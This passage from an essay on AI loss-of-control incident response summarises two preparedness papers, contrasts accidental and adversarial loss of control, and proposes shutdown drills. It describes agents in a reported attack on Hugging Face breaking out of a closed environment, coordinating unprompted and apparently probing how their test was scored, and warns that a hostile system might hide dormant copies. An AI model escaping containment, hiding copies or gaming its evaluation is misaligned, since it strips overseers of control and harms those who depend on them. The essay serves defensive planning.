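The sceptic's argument fails for the worst cases, because the lessons from them would come too late. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, developers would learn from it only after people had died. The same applies to an AI system that people can no longer stop.

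### Preparing for a loss of control

Researchers began planning for an AI system that escapes human control before they had an example. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published a year before the attack on Hugging Face, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation protocols and hold regular exercises, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns.

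A more detailed plan comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He limits the term to cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which probably excludes the attack on Hugging Face. For the cases that people could still bring under control, he distinguishes two kinds:

| | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
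| Example | Many agents interact too fast for people to supervise them | A system deliberately works against human control |
| Response | Circuit breakers: automatic cut-offs, prepared in advance and easy to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange | Escalation in steps, which people must authorise |
| Mildest measures | Switch off or isolate the agents | Monitor the system more closely and isolate parts of it |
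| Most drastic measures | Shut down systems in several countries at once | Shut down critical infrastructure, including power, despite catastrophic side effects |

In both cases, responders contain the system, remove the threat, and then lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on other machines, so switching everything back on too early could restart the emergency.

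He leaves detection and verification out of his plan and argues that the response should still work if they go badly. This is hard to accept, because responders have to know which kind of incident they face before they can choose between the two columns. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had features of both kinds. They coordinated without instructions, as in an accidental case, but they also broke out of a closed environment. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, but it published this on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack and too late to help responders on the first night.

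Developers can test a circuit breaker in a live drill. They could start 1,000 harmless agents on a copied system, trigger the cut-off and count how many are still running a minute later. Nobody can switch off a region's electricity for practice, so a tabletop exercise would have to cover who may order such a shutdown and what evidence they would need. The exercise should also include the decision to restart. Twelve hours after the agents stop, a manager could ask to restore the service, and the players would have to say how they know no copies remain.

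Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. The withdrawal of Fable 5 offers some small-scale evidence of whether it can. Anthropic could ask its customers which services failed during those weeks, how soon they found a substitute and what they wish they had prepared, then use the answers in an exercise about a longer shutdown.

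A designer could also take a realistic delay from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents. If the victims in the scenario were hospitals, the players would have to protect patients for the first seven days without knowing which company could switch the agents off.
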